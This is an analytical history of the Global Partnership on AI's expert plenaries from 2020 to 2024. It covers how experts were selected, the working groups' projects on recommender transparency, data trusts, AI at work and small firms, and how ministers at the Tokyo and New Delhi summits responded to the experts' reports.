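# The expert plenaries of the Global Partnership on AI, 2020 to 2024, and what ministers did with their work

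## What were the expert plenaries, and who ran them?

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an intergovernmental initiative for the responsible development and use of AI. Fourteen countries and the European Union launched it in June 2020. (It is unrelated to "general-purpose AI", which has the same abbreviation.) Until 2024, when it merged with the OECD's work on AI, GPAI held a yearly summit at which ministers met as a council and GPAI's independent experts met in a plenary. The experts, about 150 of them by 2023, made up the Multistakeholder Experts Group, or Experts Group. They spent most of the year in four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialization. The expert plenary was the only meeting of the whole group scheduled every year.

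The founders tied GPAI to the Recommendation on AI of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The Recommendation holds ten principles: five for those who build and use AI, such as transparency and safety, and five for governments, such as investing in research and preparing the labour market. In their *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the founders promised to "bridge the gap between theory and practice" through research and applied projects. GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), the rulebook its Members approved in Tokyo, limited this work to applying AI and putting the OECD principles into practice. The rules excluded national defence and the drafting of high-level norms.

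### The plan for an International Panel

Canada and France had first wanted a body closer to a scientific advisory panel than to a workshop for applied projects. On 7 June 2018, shortly before a G7 summit, Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron announced that they would seek to create an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Under the mandate on the Prime Minister of Canada's website, the panel would produce reports and assessments at its members' request to guide AI policy.

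The plan for the meetings changed much less. On 16 May 2019 the Canadian minister Navdeep Bains and the French secretary of state Cédric O presented the panel's structure in Paris. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019), the panel would have a steering committee, a secretariat, working groups and an annual conference of experts called the "Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary". The same name appears in the organisation chart of the French government's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, an undated draft fact sheet. In that draft, the experts would carry out the panel's work plan and meet once a year to produce a report, while a yearly high-level meeting would set the direction. The two-part summit was therefore planned at least a year before GPAI existed.

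Under the French draft, countries in the panel were to "commit to consider and advance" the panel's observations and conclusions. The 2022 rules left this line out, and GPAI's Members made no such commitment to their experts.

### Four summits

| Summit | Dates | Host | Chair of the Experts Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal (online) | 3–4 December 2020 | Canada | Joanna Shields |
| Paris | 11–12 November 2021 | France | Joanna Shields |
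| Tokyo | 21–22 November 2022 | Japan | Joanna Shields, handing over to Inma Martinez |
| New Delhi | December 2023 | India | Inma Martinez |

According to GPAI's own pages, Trudeau spoke at the Montreal meeting on 3 December 2020 (*Remarks by Prime Minister of Canada Justin Trudeau*, 2020), and Shields opened the expert plenary on 4 December (*Why This Matters*, 2020). Shields, a former British minister for internet safety, was then running the drug discovery company BenevolentAI. More than 200 experts took part online, with 14 ministerial-level participants from nine countries (Canadian Manufacturing, *Canada concludes plenary of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, 2020).

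The Paris summit opened on 11 November 2021, when Canada handed the chair of GPAI's Council to France (Government of Canada, *Minister Champagne attends the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Paris Summit*, 2021). *GPAI 2021* (2021), from the Chilean branch of Inria, the French institute that led the summit, gives the dates of both days.

Official texts use the word "plenary" loosely. The Canadian release applies it to the whole Paris summit, while GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) uses "Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary" as the name for the community of experts. The Paris programme, in ActuIA's *Suivez en direct la seconde journée du sommet annuel du Partenariat mondial* (2021), gives the actual meeting 75 minutes late on the second afternoon. That is not long for 100 to 150 people to discuss a year's work, so most of the substance must have come up in the separate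 working group sessions.

### Who the experts were

Each Member could nominate up to three experts to the plenary, and anyone with relevant expertise could nominate themselves. Self-nomination began in 2021 with 15 places. Candidates sent a curriculum vitae and a statement of interest, and the support centres in Montreal and Paris ran the competition. Under the 2022 rules, applications went to the secretariat at the OECD instead. In both periods the Steering Committee, a joint body of governments and experts, selected the candidates, and the Members' Council confirmed its choices.

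Experts served renewable three-year terms. They served as individuals, not as representatives of a country or employer, and did not have to be nationals of a Member. They had to declare that they had no conflict of interest. GPAI did not pay them. In 2021 it expected each expert to spend six to eight hours a month on working group meetings and to find their own travel funding, which they could request from their governments or employers.

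The rules also set a ceiling of six experts per Member. IndiaAI's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an Indian government page for the New Delhi summit, lists 29 Members (28 countries and the European Union), which puts the ceiling at 174, 24 more than the 150 experts of 2023. If every Member had used its full quota of three, government nominees would have filled 87 places, half of the maximum, and the other half could only have gone to people who had put themselves forward. That even split would fit the rules' instruction to balance the two kinds of expert, but 87 is the most that governments could have nominated, and the actual split in 2023 may have been quite different.

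The balance between sectors was poor. In GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023), the experts gave these shares:

| Sector | Share of experts, 2023 | Rough number out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 56% | 84 |
| Industry | 21% | 32 |
| Civil society | 8% | 12 |
| International organisations | 7% | 10 |
| Government institutions | 6% | 9 |
| Trade unions | 2% | 3 |

A third of the experts were women, and the group wanted more women and more experts from lower-income countries. About three experts were trade unionists, a strikingly small number given that one of the four working groups dealt with the future of work. The Steering Committee made up for some of this by reserving one seat each for science, industry, civil society, trade unions and international organisations, which gave the trade unionists as many reserved seats as the more than eighty scientists.

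### How themes, projects and results moved through the system

Every Member sat on GPAI's Council, which had the final say. The Council met once a year as the Ministerial Council, attended by ministers or their deputies, and three times a year as the Executive Council, where officials did most of the approving. The chairs of the Council and the Experts Group co-chaired the Steering Committee, which stood between the Council and the experts.

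The first elected committee had five governments and six experts, as ActuIA reported. The 2022 rules provided for six of each, with one government seat reserved for an emerging or developing country. The experts thus lost their one-seat majority, though it would have meant little under the new rules, which required two-thirds of the votes for a contested decision. That was eight out of twelve, more than either side had.

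Each year the Experts Group proposed themes for the following year. The government next in line to chair the Council then drafted its own proposal, using the experts' themes as one of its starting points and consulting the current and previous chairs. The Executive Council discussed the draft and sent a final version to the ministers for approval.

It is hard to tell how many of the experts' ideas survived this, but the Members' priorities seem to have taken precedence. In GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report*, which covers 2022, the experts arranged their priorities under four headings of their own, including participatory governance and wider access to the economic benefits of AI. A year later, they organised their work around four priorities that they said Members had identified: a resilient society, climate change, human rights and global health. At least one of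 these, human rights, had been a GPAI priority since 2021.

A working group proposed projects to the Steering Committee, which had drawn up guidance for such proposals. The committee combined the proposals into the Work Plan, the yearly list of projects, and had to consult a working group before changing its proposals. The Executive Council then approved the plan. The working group next picked at least three of its experts to lead each project, and sent drafts or progress reports to the Steering Committee and the Executive Council for comment. Governments could therefore influence a project at the start and comment on it along the way, but they did not write its drafts. The plan the experts presented for 2024 had 25 projects, 12 of them new.

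All the leaders of a project had to approve its report or tool, which then named the experts who had approved it. Only the experts in the working group were responsible for it. The whole Experts Group then reviewed it before it went to the Council. An editorial committee of leading experts also condensed the year's work into an annual report with recommendations, which went to the ministers.

Under GPAI's rules, the Ministerial Council "welcomes and discusses" the annual report and the working groups' results. It could issue public statements or recommendations based on them "when appropriate". No rule obliged ministers to answer or carry out the experts' recommendations, and GPAI membership created no legally binding duties. The experts' reports carried a notice that the opinions were personal and not necessarily those of GPAI or its Members. This allowed the experts to publish a report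 without governments agreeing with it, but it also made the report easy to set aside.

In the foreword to the 2022 report, Shields asked Members to turn the research into practical action and to trust and listen to the experts. Shields called the report "a first humble step" and a starting point that had to become a yearly habit. The working groups had reported individually at the Montreal summit, but a joint synthesis on this scale apparently came only with the third summit, although the French draft had already included plans for a yearly report.

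### The centres in Montreal and Paris

At six to eight hours each, 150 experts supplied between 900 and 1,200 hours of work a month, roughly as much as six to eight full-time employees. The work came in small pieces from busy people in many time zones, so two institutes organised the meetings, hired researchers and kept the accounts. These institutes were first called centres of expertise and later expert support centres.

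The International Centre of Expertise in Montréal on Artificial Intelligence (CEIMIA) supported the working groups on responsible AI and data governance, including a subgroup on AI and the pandemic. The Paris centre, at Inria, the French national research institute for digital science, supported the working groups on the future of work and on innovation and commercialization.

Both centres were nationally funded, according to the *Inria Centre of the GPAI Expert Community* page. Canada promised CEIMIA up to C$10 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne presents Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence priorities for 2021* (2021). Quebec had already committed another C$5 million to bring an international AI organisation to Montreal, according to BetaKit's *Canadian, Quebec governments pledge $15 million to create AI centre in Montréal*.

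GPAI also had a secretariat at the OECD, and its duties were fairly strictly separated from those of the centres. The secretariat worked for the governments. It prepared the meetings of the Council and the Steering Committee, and ran the elections for the Council's next chair and for government seats on the committee. It also coordinated administration across GPAI, but its role expressly excluded the experts' technical and substantive work. The centres, which worked for the experts, planned the meetings of the working groups and the Experts Group, helped with projects and the annual report, and ran the elections for the Experts Group's chair and the experts' seats on the Steering Committee.

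The centres had their largest role in the summits at the beginning. The founders had given them the task of planning the yearly expert plenary, and CEIMIA organised the entire Montreal summit of 2020, GPAI's first major event. Inria led the Paris summit a year later. Its programme had sessions for each working group and the pandemic subgroup, as well as reports on ten topics from that year's work plan. Inria Chile added a side event on AI in Latin America. Under the 2022 rules, the country in the chair hosted and organised the summit with help from the secretariat, and the centres assisted only with the expert plenary.

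They also tried to bring experts and governments together between summits. CEIMIA had proposed a joint workshop for officials and experts for several years before one took place in Montreal on 25 and 26 September 2023, with 80 participants from 18 countries. Martinez, by then chair of the Experts Group, wrote in GPAI's report for that year that it happened because the experts and the centres "fought hard for it".

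Most project money also went through the centres. They could accept contributions from Members and others, and sign contracts with outside researchers and firms. Before any collaboration that involved significant funds or support, they had to inform the Executive Council and the Steering Committee, and a single Member's objection could stop it, although the organisation otherwise decided by two-thirds. The rules also allowed for a shared fund of seed money under the secretariat, once the Executive Council had written procedures for it.

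All Members were expected to share the cost of the secretariat equally, but no such rule covered the experts' work. That work depended on two governments until December 2023, when, according to CEIMIA's *Annual Report 2023-24* (2025), Members chose a third centre, at a research institute in Tokyo. In their 2023 report, the experts named Canada and France as the source of the basic yearly funding for projects and told the other Members that the new proposals for 2024 would need additional money.

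## What did the working groups report and show?

The working groups were about five months old when they presented at the Montreal summit in December 2020. They brought mandates, surveys of existing work and first recommendations. Most of the recommendations were about what GPAI's own groups should do next.

| Group | Size in 2020 | Brought to Montreal |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI | 30 members | Catalogue of existing projects, plan for up to five committees |
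| Data governance | 27 experts and 2 observers | Framework for its own work, outside study of the role of data in AI |
| Future of work | 27 experts | 53 cases of AI in companies, plan for a "Living Lab" |
| Innovation and commercialization | 30 experts | Survey of business models and of obstacles for companies and governments |
| Pandemic response (subgroup) | 21 members | Catalogue of AI tools for COVID-19, three priorities |

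Outside consultants did much of the work. According to GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2020), the responsible AI group held a tender and chose The Future Society, a think tank, to catalogue projects and suggest new ones. The pandemic subgroup hired the same think tank, which delivered its final report on 23 November, ten days before the summit. Members then had 48 hours to score the recommendations from 1 to 5, according to GPAI's *AI & Pandemic Response Working Group Report* (2020). They chose a framework for governing health data, public information about tools such as contact tracing apps, and direct support for projects that could bring quick relief.

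The data governance group commissioned its study from the University of Edinburgh and the firm Trilateral Research, according to GPAI's *Data Governance Working Group Report* (2020). GPAI (2020) published the study on 7 December, three days after the summit ended. It covered data gaps in pandemic response, criminal justice and technology for under-resourced languages. The innovation and commercialization group relied on what its members already knew. In GPAI's *Innovation & Commercialization Working Group Report* (2020), they described their work as "setting the stage" and admitted that they had listed problems without working out the solutions in enough detail.

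### From definitions to practice

GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2025), which evidently dates from 2022 although the OECD posted it three years later, describes a three-year course for the group's projects. The group had defined the issues in 2021 and studied them in more depth in 2022, and it planned to find partners and put the results into practice in 2023.

The pandemic work followed this course fairly closely but ran a little late. The responsible AI group absorbed the subgroup in February 2022 and published summaries of promising tools a month later. In December 2023 it published a report on an ensemble model, which combines several models to forecast the spread and economic effects of COVID-19. Case studies followed in November 2024, according to the list in the OECD's *Working Group on Responsible AI*.

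Projects that started later had less time. In 2023 the group took up a "sandbox" for public procurement, a controlled setting in which officials could test ways of buying AI. Aditya Mohan, one of its leaders, said in IndiaAI's *Leveraging AI Potential By Ensuring Adoption of Responsible AI* that the team had reviewed existing guidance that year and planned to build the sandbox the next. In their annual report for 2023, GPAI's experts counted 18 projects as delivered, but "delivered" could mean anything from a review of existing work to a usable tool.

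The Responsible AI Strategy for the Environment (RAISE) produced mostly documents. Its experts wanted to help governments use AI against climate change and biodiversity loss, and to measure AI's own environmental impact. They presented a roadmap for governments at the COP26 climate conference in 2021. A year later they published a second roadmap, on biodiversity, and a report with the OECD on the environmental impact of AI computing.

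RAISE also planned four booklets to help the energy, transport, agriculture and industry sectors prepare for AI. The one on electricity came out in December 2022. The OECD list, which runs to November 2024, includes another report on AI readiness but no separate booklets for the other three sectors. The 2022 annual report described a data catalogue for net zero and a transport project with the city of Toulouse, both still at the planning stage.

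### Social Media Governance

The computer scientists Alistair Knott, in New Zealand, and Dino Pedreschi, in Pisa, led the responsible AI group's project on social media recommender systems. These programs choose which posts each user sees and in what order.

A recommender system learns from what users click, like or share, and then offers them more of the same. But users can only react to posts the system has already chosen for them, so its earlier choices affect the data it learns from later. In *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance*, Knott, Hannah and colleagues (2021) argued that this loop could lead people into ever narrower kinds of content. Since people also tend to share messages that express outrage or attack political opponents, some might drift towards extremism. Theoretical models showed that this could happen, but it was much less clear whether it did happen on real platforms,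 and the experts thought outsiders had no good way to find out.

Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, went through the outside methods and found something wrong with each:

- Population studies compare social media use with political attitudes across large groups. One found that polarisation in the United States had grown most among people over 65, who used social media less than younger people did, which suggests some other cause. But older people are also more trusting of what they read online, and researchers can hardly account for every difference of this kind.
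- Browser logging records what volunteers see and click. People who are susceptible to radicalisation may be less willing to volunteer.
- Some platforms publish data about their recommendations. YouTube's data described what an anonymous user with no history would see, which is of little help in studying a system that personalises everything.
- Robot accounts can follow recommended links and report where they lead, but real people may not follow them.
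- Researchers can also ask volunteers to use a platform in different ways. In a trial in East Jerusalem, one group of new Twitter users gave the recommender system information about themselves and another group started from scratch. This came closest to a proper test, but the sample was small and the researchers could not be sure that everyone followed the instructions.

The results were just as mixed. Some researchers found that recommender systems led towards extreme content, some found small effects and some found none.

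To separate the effect of a recommender system from other influences, somebody has to change the system for randomly chosen users. Platforms routinely do this in A/B tests, where they give random groups of users different versions of the system and compare the groups' behaviour, usually to learn which version keeps people on the platform.

Only one study of this kind was public by 2022, and it came from Twitter. When the company introduced a personalised feed in 2016, it kept some users on the old chronological one. Huszár and colleagues later compared more than 11 million of these users with over 46 million who had the personalised feed. They found that the recommender system amplified every category of political content they examined.

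Knott and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a platform add a few measurements to the tests it was already running. These would show whether different versions of the recommender system changed how users related to terrorist and violent extremist content. The company could also use stored records to estimate how people would have reacted to a version they never saw. New Zealand was the case study. Its government invited one company, which the experts did not name, and the experts had a first meeting with the company's engineers.

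Choosing what to measure was difficult. One option was to track users' searches for extremist material, their attempts to post it, and their past views of items that the platform recognised as extremist only later. This would be a valid measure, but so few people do these things that a test could easily miss a small difference between groups.

The other option was to look for signs that people were moving in that direction. A platform could count how often they engaged with borderline content, or rate everything they viewed on a scale from 0 (unrelated to extremism) to 1 (extremist material). Such a measure would include data from many more users, so it would pick up smaller differences. But if one group averaged 0.1 and another 0.2, it would be hard to tell whether anyone had come closer to violence. Knott and colleagues raised this problem, and presented all their measures as starting points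 for a discussion with engineers.

The design protected trade secrets and user data by letting outsiders learn what effects the algorithm had without seeing its code or the personal records it worked on. Users would not notice any change, because the company would have tested the same versions anyway.

This protection had drawbacks. The company would run the experiment on its own data, so outsiders would need some form of audit before they could trust the results. The study could also compare only versions of the system that the company had chosen to try. If all of them pushed people towards extremism equally, the study would find no difference between the groups. Twitter's study had avoided this problem because its control group had no personalised feed.

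A year later, no study had taken place, but the United States and New Zealand, together with Twitter and Microsoft, had announced a pilot using privacy technology from an organisation called OpenMined. The announcement came at a summit of the Christchurch Call, an initiative against extremist content online that followed the 2019 mosque attacks in Christchurch. Knott and colleagues welcomed the pilot but warned that software could not replace conversations with company engineers. So far they had mostly met lawyers and policy staff. Elon Musk's acquisition of Twitter became public as their report went to press.

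In the 2022 annual report, the experts wrote that the project had "successfully pushed for the implementation of pilot projects", but the pilot had only just been announced. No title in the OECD list suggests that a platform completed the study the experts had proposed.

In 2023 the project turned to AI-generated content. Its main product, a paper that the OECD list dates to July, proposed that companies be allowed to release the most advanced foundation models, the large general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, only together with a way to detect their output. Governments could impose this condition by law, whereas the earlier study had depended on the goodwill of platforms. The condition would not affect models that were already public.

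The project also continued its work on harmful content with a December 2023 report on political hate speech during two Indian elections. The report proposed that platforms use semi-public data to train the programs that flag such posts, since outsiders could not examine a company's private collections.

### Data trusts and privacy technology

The data governance group presented two projects at the Paris summit. Both had started with seed money from CEIMIA, the Montreal centre, according to GPAI (2021). The data justice project produced guides for policymakers, developers and affected communities with the help of 12 partner organisations in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Oceania.

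The other was about data trusts, in which trustees look after data on behalf of the people it concerns. The experts hoped these trusts would make people more willing to share data for a public purpose. With the Open Data Institute in Britain and the Aapti Institute in India, they reviewed existing designs and laws, then studied three possible uses related to climate change: cycling in London, small farms in India, and climate migration in Peru. They concluded that trusts needed secure funding and suitable laws.

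GPAI's experts wrote in their 2022 annual report that the project demonstrated the feasibility and benefits of data institutions "in real-world scenarios", but the products they listed were a review and an exploration of the three cases, not a working trust. By then the group was also interested in other kinds of data institution. Thomas Nkoudou, a Cameroonian researcher at CEIMIA, was asking refugees and support organisations around Lake Chad what they would expect from an institution that held their data.

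A newer project covered privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people use data without giving everyone access to it. In federated learning, for example, several hospitals can train a shared model while each keeps its patient records on its own computers. The group wanted to demonstrate such methods in practice. In 2022 it chose two subjects, pandemics and sustainable transport, found a partner in Singapore and set up a forum for similar initiatives.

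The demonstrations were due in 2023, but in the same annual report the experts listed "delivering practical demonstrations" among the joint work of GPAI's first two years.

### AI in the workplace

The future of work group collected its own evidence from the start. According to GPAI's *Future of Work Working Group Report* (2020), the group's experts wrote a questionnaire about why a company had introduced an AI system, whether workers had helped design it, and how jobs and working conditions had changed. From 2021, students also carried out interviews. The collection grew from 53 cases in 2020 to 140 in 2022, covering more than 15 countries.

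From the first 53 cases, the experts concluded that some AI systems improved working conditions, and that the technology worked best when it supported people instead of replacing them. They also found that companies needed to talk more with unions and employers' organisations. They called these findings exploratory, which seems right. The interviews can show how AI changed particular workplaces, but not how common the changes are, since the companies that agreed to an interview may well be the ones that had good results. The experts argued in 2022 that the collection was neutral because they and their students had gathered the cases, but that does not correct for which companies agreed to take part.

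The experts also wrote ten principles for fair work with AI, after consulting governments, employers and workers. The principles interpret the OECD's general ones for the workplace and cover areas such as safety, equity and jobs that will last. The experts then planned to carry out one detailed case study and to score organisations against the principles, using the method of the Fairwork foundation, which rates working conditions. A 2024 Fairwork report on AI in Amazon's warehouses appears in the OECD's *The Future of Work Working Group* and may be the planned case study.

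The Living Lab was announced in Montreal as a place to try out AI for work. By the Tokyo summit it was a basic website, which students from India had helped to build. Chatbots and virtual reality were planned for later.

### Small firms and standard licences

The innovation and commercialization group focused on small and medium-sized firms, which often lack the skills, data and equipment to use AI. With technical help from AI Singapore, a national AI programme, the group built a web portal that governments could adapt for their own countries.

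A firm using the portal answers questions that place it at one of four levels, from "AI Unaware" to "AI Competent". It can then look through examples of what similar firms have done and search for a supplier. The portal also rates suppliers, partly on ethics, and lists only those that do well enough. France, Germany, Poland and Singapore tested it. The experts expected the portal to lead more firms to adopt AI, but their 2022 annual report had no figures for how many firms had used it or what they had done afterwards. A version for farmers was at an earlier stage, with a library of examples and a first website planned for December 2023.

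Another project dealt with the legal side of sharing data. Programmers can publish software under a standard open-source licence, and writers and artists can use Creative Commons, but no equally common agreement existed for data or trained AI models. Organisations that wanted to share them had to work out their own terms, which was expensive for small firms.

The group published a basic guide to intellectual property in 2021 and a preliminary report on data and model licences a year later. GPAI's *Working Group on Innovation and Commercialization* also lists a November 2023 report on contracts for sharing data and models. The experts held workshops with Duke University in the United States and the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich. At the end of 2023, GPAI's experts still said they wanted to help develop standard terms.

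### The first annual report

For the Tokyo summit of 2022, the experts combined the work of all four groups into one report with 12 recommendations to governments. The first was that Members should consider adopting projects from the 2023 Work Plan, by joining a project's steering group or helping to expand it and put it into practice. The other 11 came under four "pillars":

| Pillar | Recommendations to governments |
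|---|---|
| AI for the UN Sustainable Development Goals | Launch "Grand Challenges" for responsible AI; develop tools to assess how AI affects the goals |
| Participation of affected communities | Invest in institutions that look after and share data; give workers a say when employers introduce AI |
| New technology and human rights | Broaden data rights in law; encourage experiments with privacy technology; consider AI regulation or industry guidelines |
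| Wider access to economic benefits | Inform people about AI at work; exchange strategies internationally; help small firms adopt AI; support AI training for the general public |

Ten of the 12 recommendations were only that governments "consider" something. The one on regulation was especially vague, since Members could choose between formal rules for AI and guidelines for industry. A government could have followed it by adopting almost any policy, or by considering the options and adopting none.

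The Grand Challenges were more concrete. They would be contests with a clear goal, like the American military's competition for self-driving vehicles. The experts suggested criteria such as partnerships between richer and poorer countries and results within 15 to 20 months. They put the cost at between 250,000 and several million, without specifying a currency.

In the same report, published shortly before the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, GPAI's experts warned that foundation models were opaque and hard to control, and that people could use them for misinformation and fraud. They also said that companies did most of the research because few others could afford the computing power. They made the social effects of these models a priority for GPAI's own work, but none of the 12 recommendations to governments mentioned them.

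## What did ministers and governments do with the experts' work?

At the first two summits, ministers apparently gave the experts no joint reply. The OECD's *GPAI Declarations*, a list of the texts that GPAI's ministers have adopted, begins with Tokyo in November 2022. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Results of GPAI Summit 2022* (2022), called the Tokyo text the first ministers' declaration for a GPAI summit. The ministers' Council had met three times before Tokyo without issuing one.

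The best-documented response from 2021 is Macron's speech at the opening session of the Paris summit. He asked the experts to be a "beacon" for governments, told them that heads of state were counting on them, and said governments would then "decide on collective rules". GPAI's experts quoted these words approvingly in their 2022 annual report. The speech must have sounded to them as if their advice would feed into regulation, but the rules that Members approved a year later excluded drafting high-level norms from GPAI's work.

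### The experts' complaint and the Tokyo declaration

GPAI's experts came to Tokyo in 2022 with a complaint about how they and governments worked together. In that year's report, they wrote that the organisation could only fulfil its mission if the two groups worked together continuously, from the first idea for a project to its implementation. Their top priority was for Members to review and strengthen this connection in 2023. As a first step, they asked Members to adopt projects.

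They gave four examples of the collaboration they had in mind. The British government was a partner in three, on data institutions, data justice and a data catalogue for net zero, and Singapore was the partner in the fourth, on privacy technology. France, Germany and Poland had tested the portal for small firms, but most of the 25 Members GPAI had by then do not appear as partners in any project. The experts asked for "a wider set of Member Governments".

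In their declaration, published by GPAI (2022), ministers welcomed the experts' contributions and the annual report, partly because they helped make GPAI better known. They only took note of the recommendations, which in diplomatic texts usually means that governments have seen something without agreeing to it. Ministers also described the recommendations as covering "topics to be considered by GPAI", although the experts had addressed all 12 to governments. The annual report contained a separate set of priorities for GPAI's own work, and ministers may have meant those. If so, they did not respond to the 12 recommendations.

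Ministers said more about the weak ties between Members and the experts. They encouraged Members to work closely with the experts and welcomed the revised rules, which were meant to improve this dialogue and prepare a way to finance projects. The main idea for financing was a pooled fund, which would make the projects less dependent on Canada and France.

Alan Paic, the head of GPAI's secretariat, said in October 2023 that pooled seed money was one source of project funding, according to the machine-written summary in Digital Watch's *GPAI* (2023). A month later, the experts still relied on Canada and France for their basic funding.

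### The town hall on generative AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT eight days after the Tokyo summit. The United States then asked Inma Martinez, the new chair of the Experts Group, for a quick analysis of how generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other content) would add to existing problems. In January 2023 Martinez took the request to the support centres and the working group leaders, and proposed a "town hall" where Members could question the experts directly.

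The meeting took place on 15 May, more than three months after the request for a quick analysis. In GPAI's annual report for 2023, Martinez wrote that the experts had been able to react because the chair had a direct relationship with one of the Members. If so, GPAI still had no regular way for a government to put an urgent question to its experts two and a half years after its launch.

Members asked which risks existing regulation missed, and whether large language models needed special requirements because people could adapt them to so many uses. Others asked about copyright, personal data and ways to tell AI-generated content from human work. The experts offered to answer further questions after the meeting. Their own account contains only one clear recommendation, to give scientists and AI developers access to the resources they needed so that companies would not dominate the technology's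 development.

The G7 summit in Hiroshima began four days later. Its leaders started the Hiroshima process, a series of talks on advanced AI, and called on GPAI to support it with practical projects. GPAI's experts presented this as a result of the town hall, but four days left little time to influence a summit text. The connection more likely came through Japan, which chaired both the G7 and GPAI that year. Yoichi Iida, who handled G7 relations at Japan's communications ministry, also co-chaired GPAI's Steering Committee, as Digital Watch's transcript shows.

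The experts compared the G7's ten areas of concern with their own projects and found that they were already working on some of those areas. They presented the comparison on 9 October at the United Nations Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto. Martinez counted 18 "solutions" in progress, and the experts counted 18 projects as delivered in 2023. If these were the same 18, the experts had mostly matched existing work to the G7's list.

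The new part was SAFE (Safety and Assurance of Generative AI), the first project to involve all four working groups. In November 2023, it was still awaiting the Council's approval. A dedicated team would deal with aspects of generative AI that the groups did not cover, answer questions from individual Members as they came up, and work with companies, start-ups and innovation labs.

### The Montreal workshop and the 2024 Work Plan

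The workshop in Montreal in September 2023 let governments help design projects from the beginning. The organisers first surveyed Members about their priorities. Officials and experts then worked in teams using the "double diamond" method, in which they collected many problems and chose the most important, then collected many solutions and chose the best. On the second day, each team drew up a roadmap and presented it to the others.

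The organisers had planned two tracks on generative AI and one on climate change. They cancelled the climate track because too few people wanted to attend, even though climate change was one of the four priorities that Members had set for the experts.

GPAI's experts counted 80 participants from 18 countries, but CEIMIA's *Activity Report* (2025) gives a total of almost 110 people. In CEIMIA's total, government delegates outnumbered GPAI experts by 59 to 19. Those two groups add up to 78 people, so the lower count may leave out organisers and other guests.

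Participants proposed 44 initiatives and gave the workshop an average rating of nine out of ten. Five ideas entered the 2024 Work Plan that the experts presented to Members:

- coordinating access to computing power;
- a "GPAI Academy", which would explain AI to the public and to specialists, partly through five-minute YouTube videos;
- auditing whether AI developers follow safety codes;
- a shared space for collaboration;
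- using AI against climate risks, which had been the subject of the cancelled track.

These made up almost half of the new projects in the plan:

| Area | Continuing projects | New projects |
|---|---|---|
| All or several working groups | 1 | 2, including SAFE |
| Responsible AI | 4 | 1 |
| Data governance | 2 | 0 |
| Future of work | 2 | 4 |
| Innovation and commercialization | 4 | 0 |
| Ideas from the workshop | 0 | 5 |
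| **Total** | **13** | **12** |

The plan was smaller than the total of 25 suggests. The five workshop ideas had no teams yet. If a Member adopted one, GPAI would put it through a faster approval procedure and then look for experts to work on it. According to GPAI's experts, all the new projects also needed money beyond what Canada and France provided. Without new sponsors, the plan therefore consisted only of the 13 projects already running.

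SAFE was in the same position, although it grew out of an American request and fitted the G7's call for practical projects. Japan offered the most concrete help. According to Digital Watch, Iida said in Kyoto that the Japanese government would provide money and staff for a proposed third support centre in Tokyo. Members chose the Tokyo centre that December to support work on generative AI.

### The New Delhi declaration

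In GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration*, adopted in New Delhi on 13 December, ministers applauded the experts' contributions to GPAI's projects and committed to "undertaking the adoption of relevant projects". The experts had asked for adoption a year earlier, so this was progress. But the commitment was subject to GPAI's shared priorities and to "country-specific contexts and priorities", which left each government free to decide which projects were relevant. Ministers did not name a project, a sum of money or a deadline.

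| Subject | Tokyo, 2022 | New Delhi, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' annual report | Welcomed | Not mentioned |
| Experts' recommendations | Noted | Not mentioned |
| Projects | Looked forward to the 2023 Work Plan | Promised to adopt "relevant projects" |
| Money for projects | Welcomed the proposed pooled fund | No mention of the fund |
| Contact with experts | Encouraged closer work | Praised the Montreal workshop and working group meetings |
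| Theme for the coming year | A resilient society | Wider access to computing power, data and other AI resources |

There was also less advice to respond to in 2023. The experts' new annual report had no equivalent of the 12 policy recommendations. Instead, the experts asked Members to consider which of the workshop's projects they would like to support, and made suggestions for future workshops. Within a year, discussion between the experts and Members had largely shifted from policy advice to projects.

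Ministers made sustainable agriculture a new priority for GPAI. They wanted AI to help farmers produce more, cope with droughts and floods, and improve the soil, and they also mentioned workers in the supply chain. Since 2022, experts in the innovation group had been working on a small project, a website to help farmers adopt AI. Ministers may have built on it or chosen the subject independently.

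India chaired GPAI in 2024, and its theme for the year was fair access to computing power, datasets and software for researchers in all Members. This was close to the experts' recommendation at the town hall and to the workshop's project on computing power. But India was itself short of these resources, and Abhishek Singh, the head of its national AI programme, was already describing the plan as India's theme in October. Here too, it is hard to tell whether the experts or the Indian government influenced the other.

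Ministers also acknowledged GPAI's contribution to three international texts of 2023: the G7's statement on the Hiroshima process, the declaration of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and a G20 declaration. They did not explain what GPAI had contributed.

### The evidence of adoption

GPAI, its support centres and its partners made nearly all the claims that the experts' work was adopted. But some claims are much stronger than others because they come with a sum of money, a named partner or a finished product.

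The strongest case of a government using the experts' work is Britain's funding of the net-zero data catalogue. The idea came from the 2021 climate roadmap, which the Centre for AI and Climate and the organisation Climate Change AI wrote for GPAI. The roadmap had 48 recommendations for governments, according to Climate Change AI's *Climate Change and AI* (2021). Britain's Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy then worked with GPAI's experts to carry out what they called the first of these, a catalogue to help AI developers find data for cutting emissions.

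CEIMIA, which received the money, put the British contribution at C$2.1 million over three years. CEIMIA's *Building a net zero data space for AI applications* describes the team's plan to study what users needed, build the catalogue and improve it with their help. The team also planned to publish standard labels that would make datasets easier to find. A government thus paid to put a specific recommendation into practice, as the experts had hoped. The Centre for AI and Climate, based in Britain, helped write the roadmap and build the catalogue, which probably made the project easier for the British government to support. Climate Change AI's announcement confirms the roadmap.

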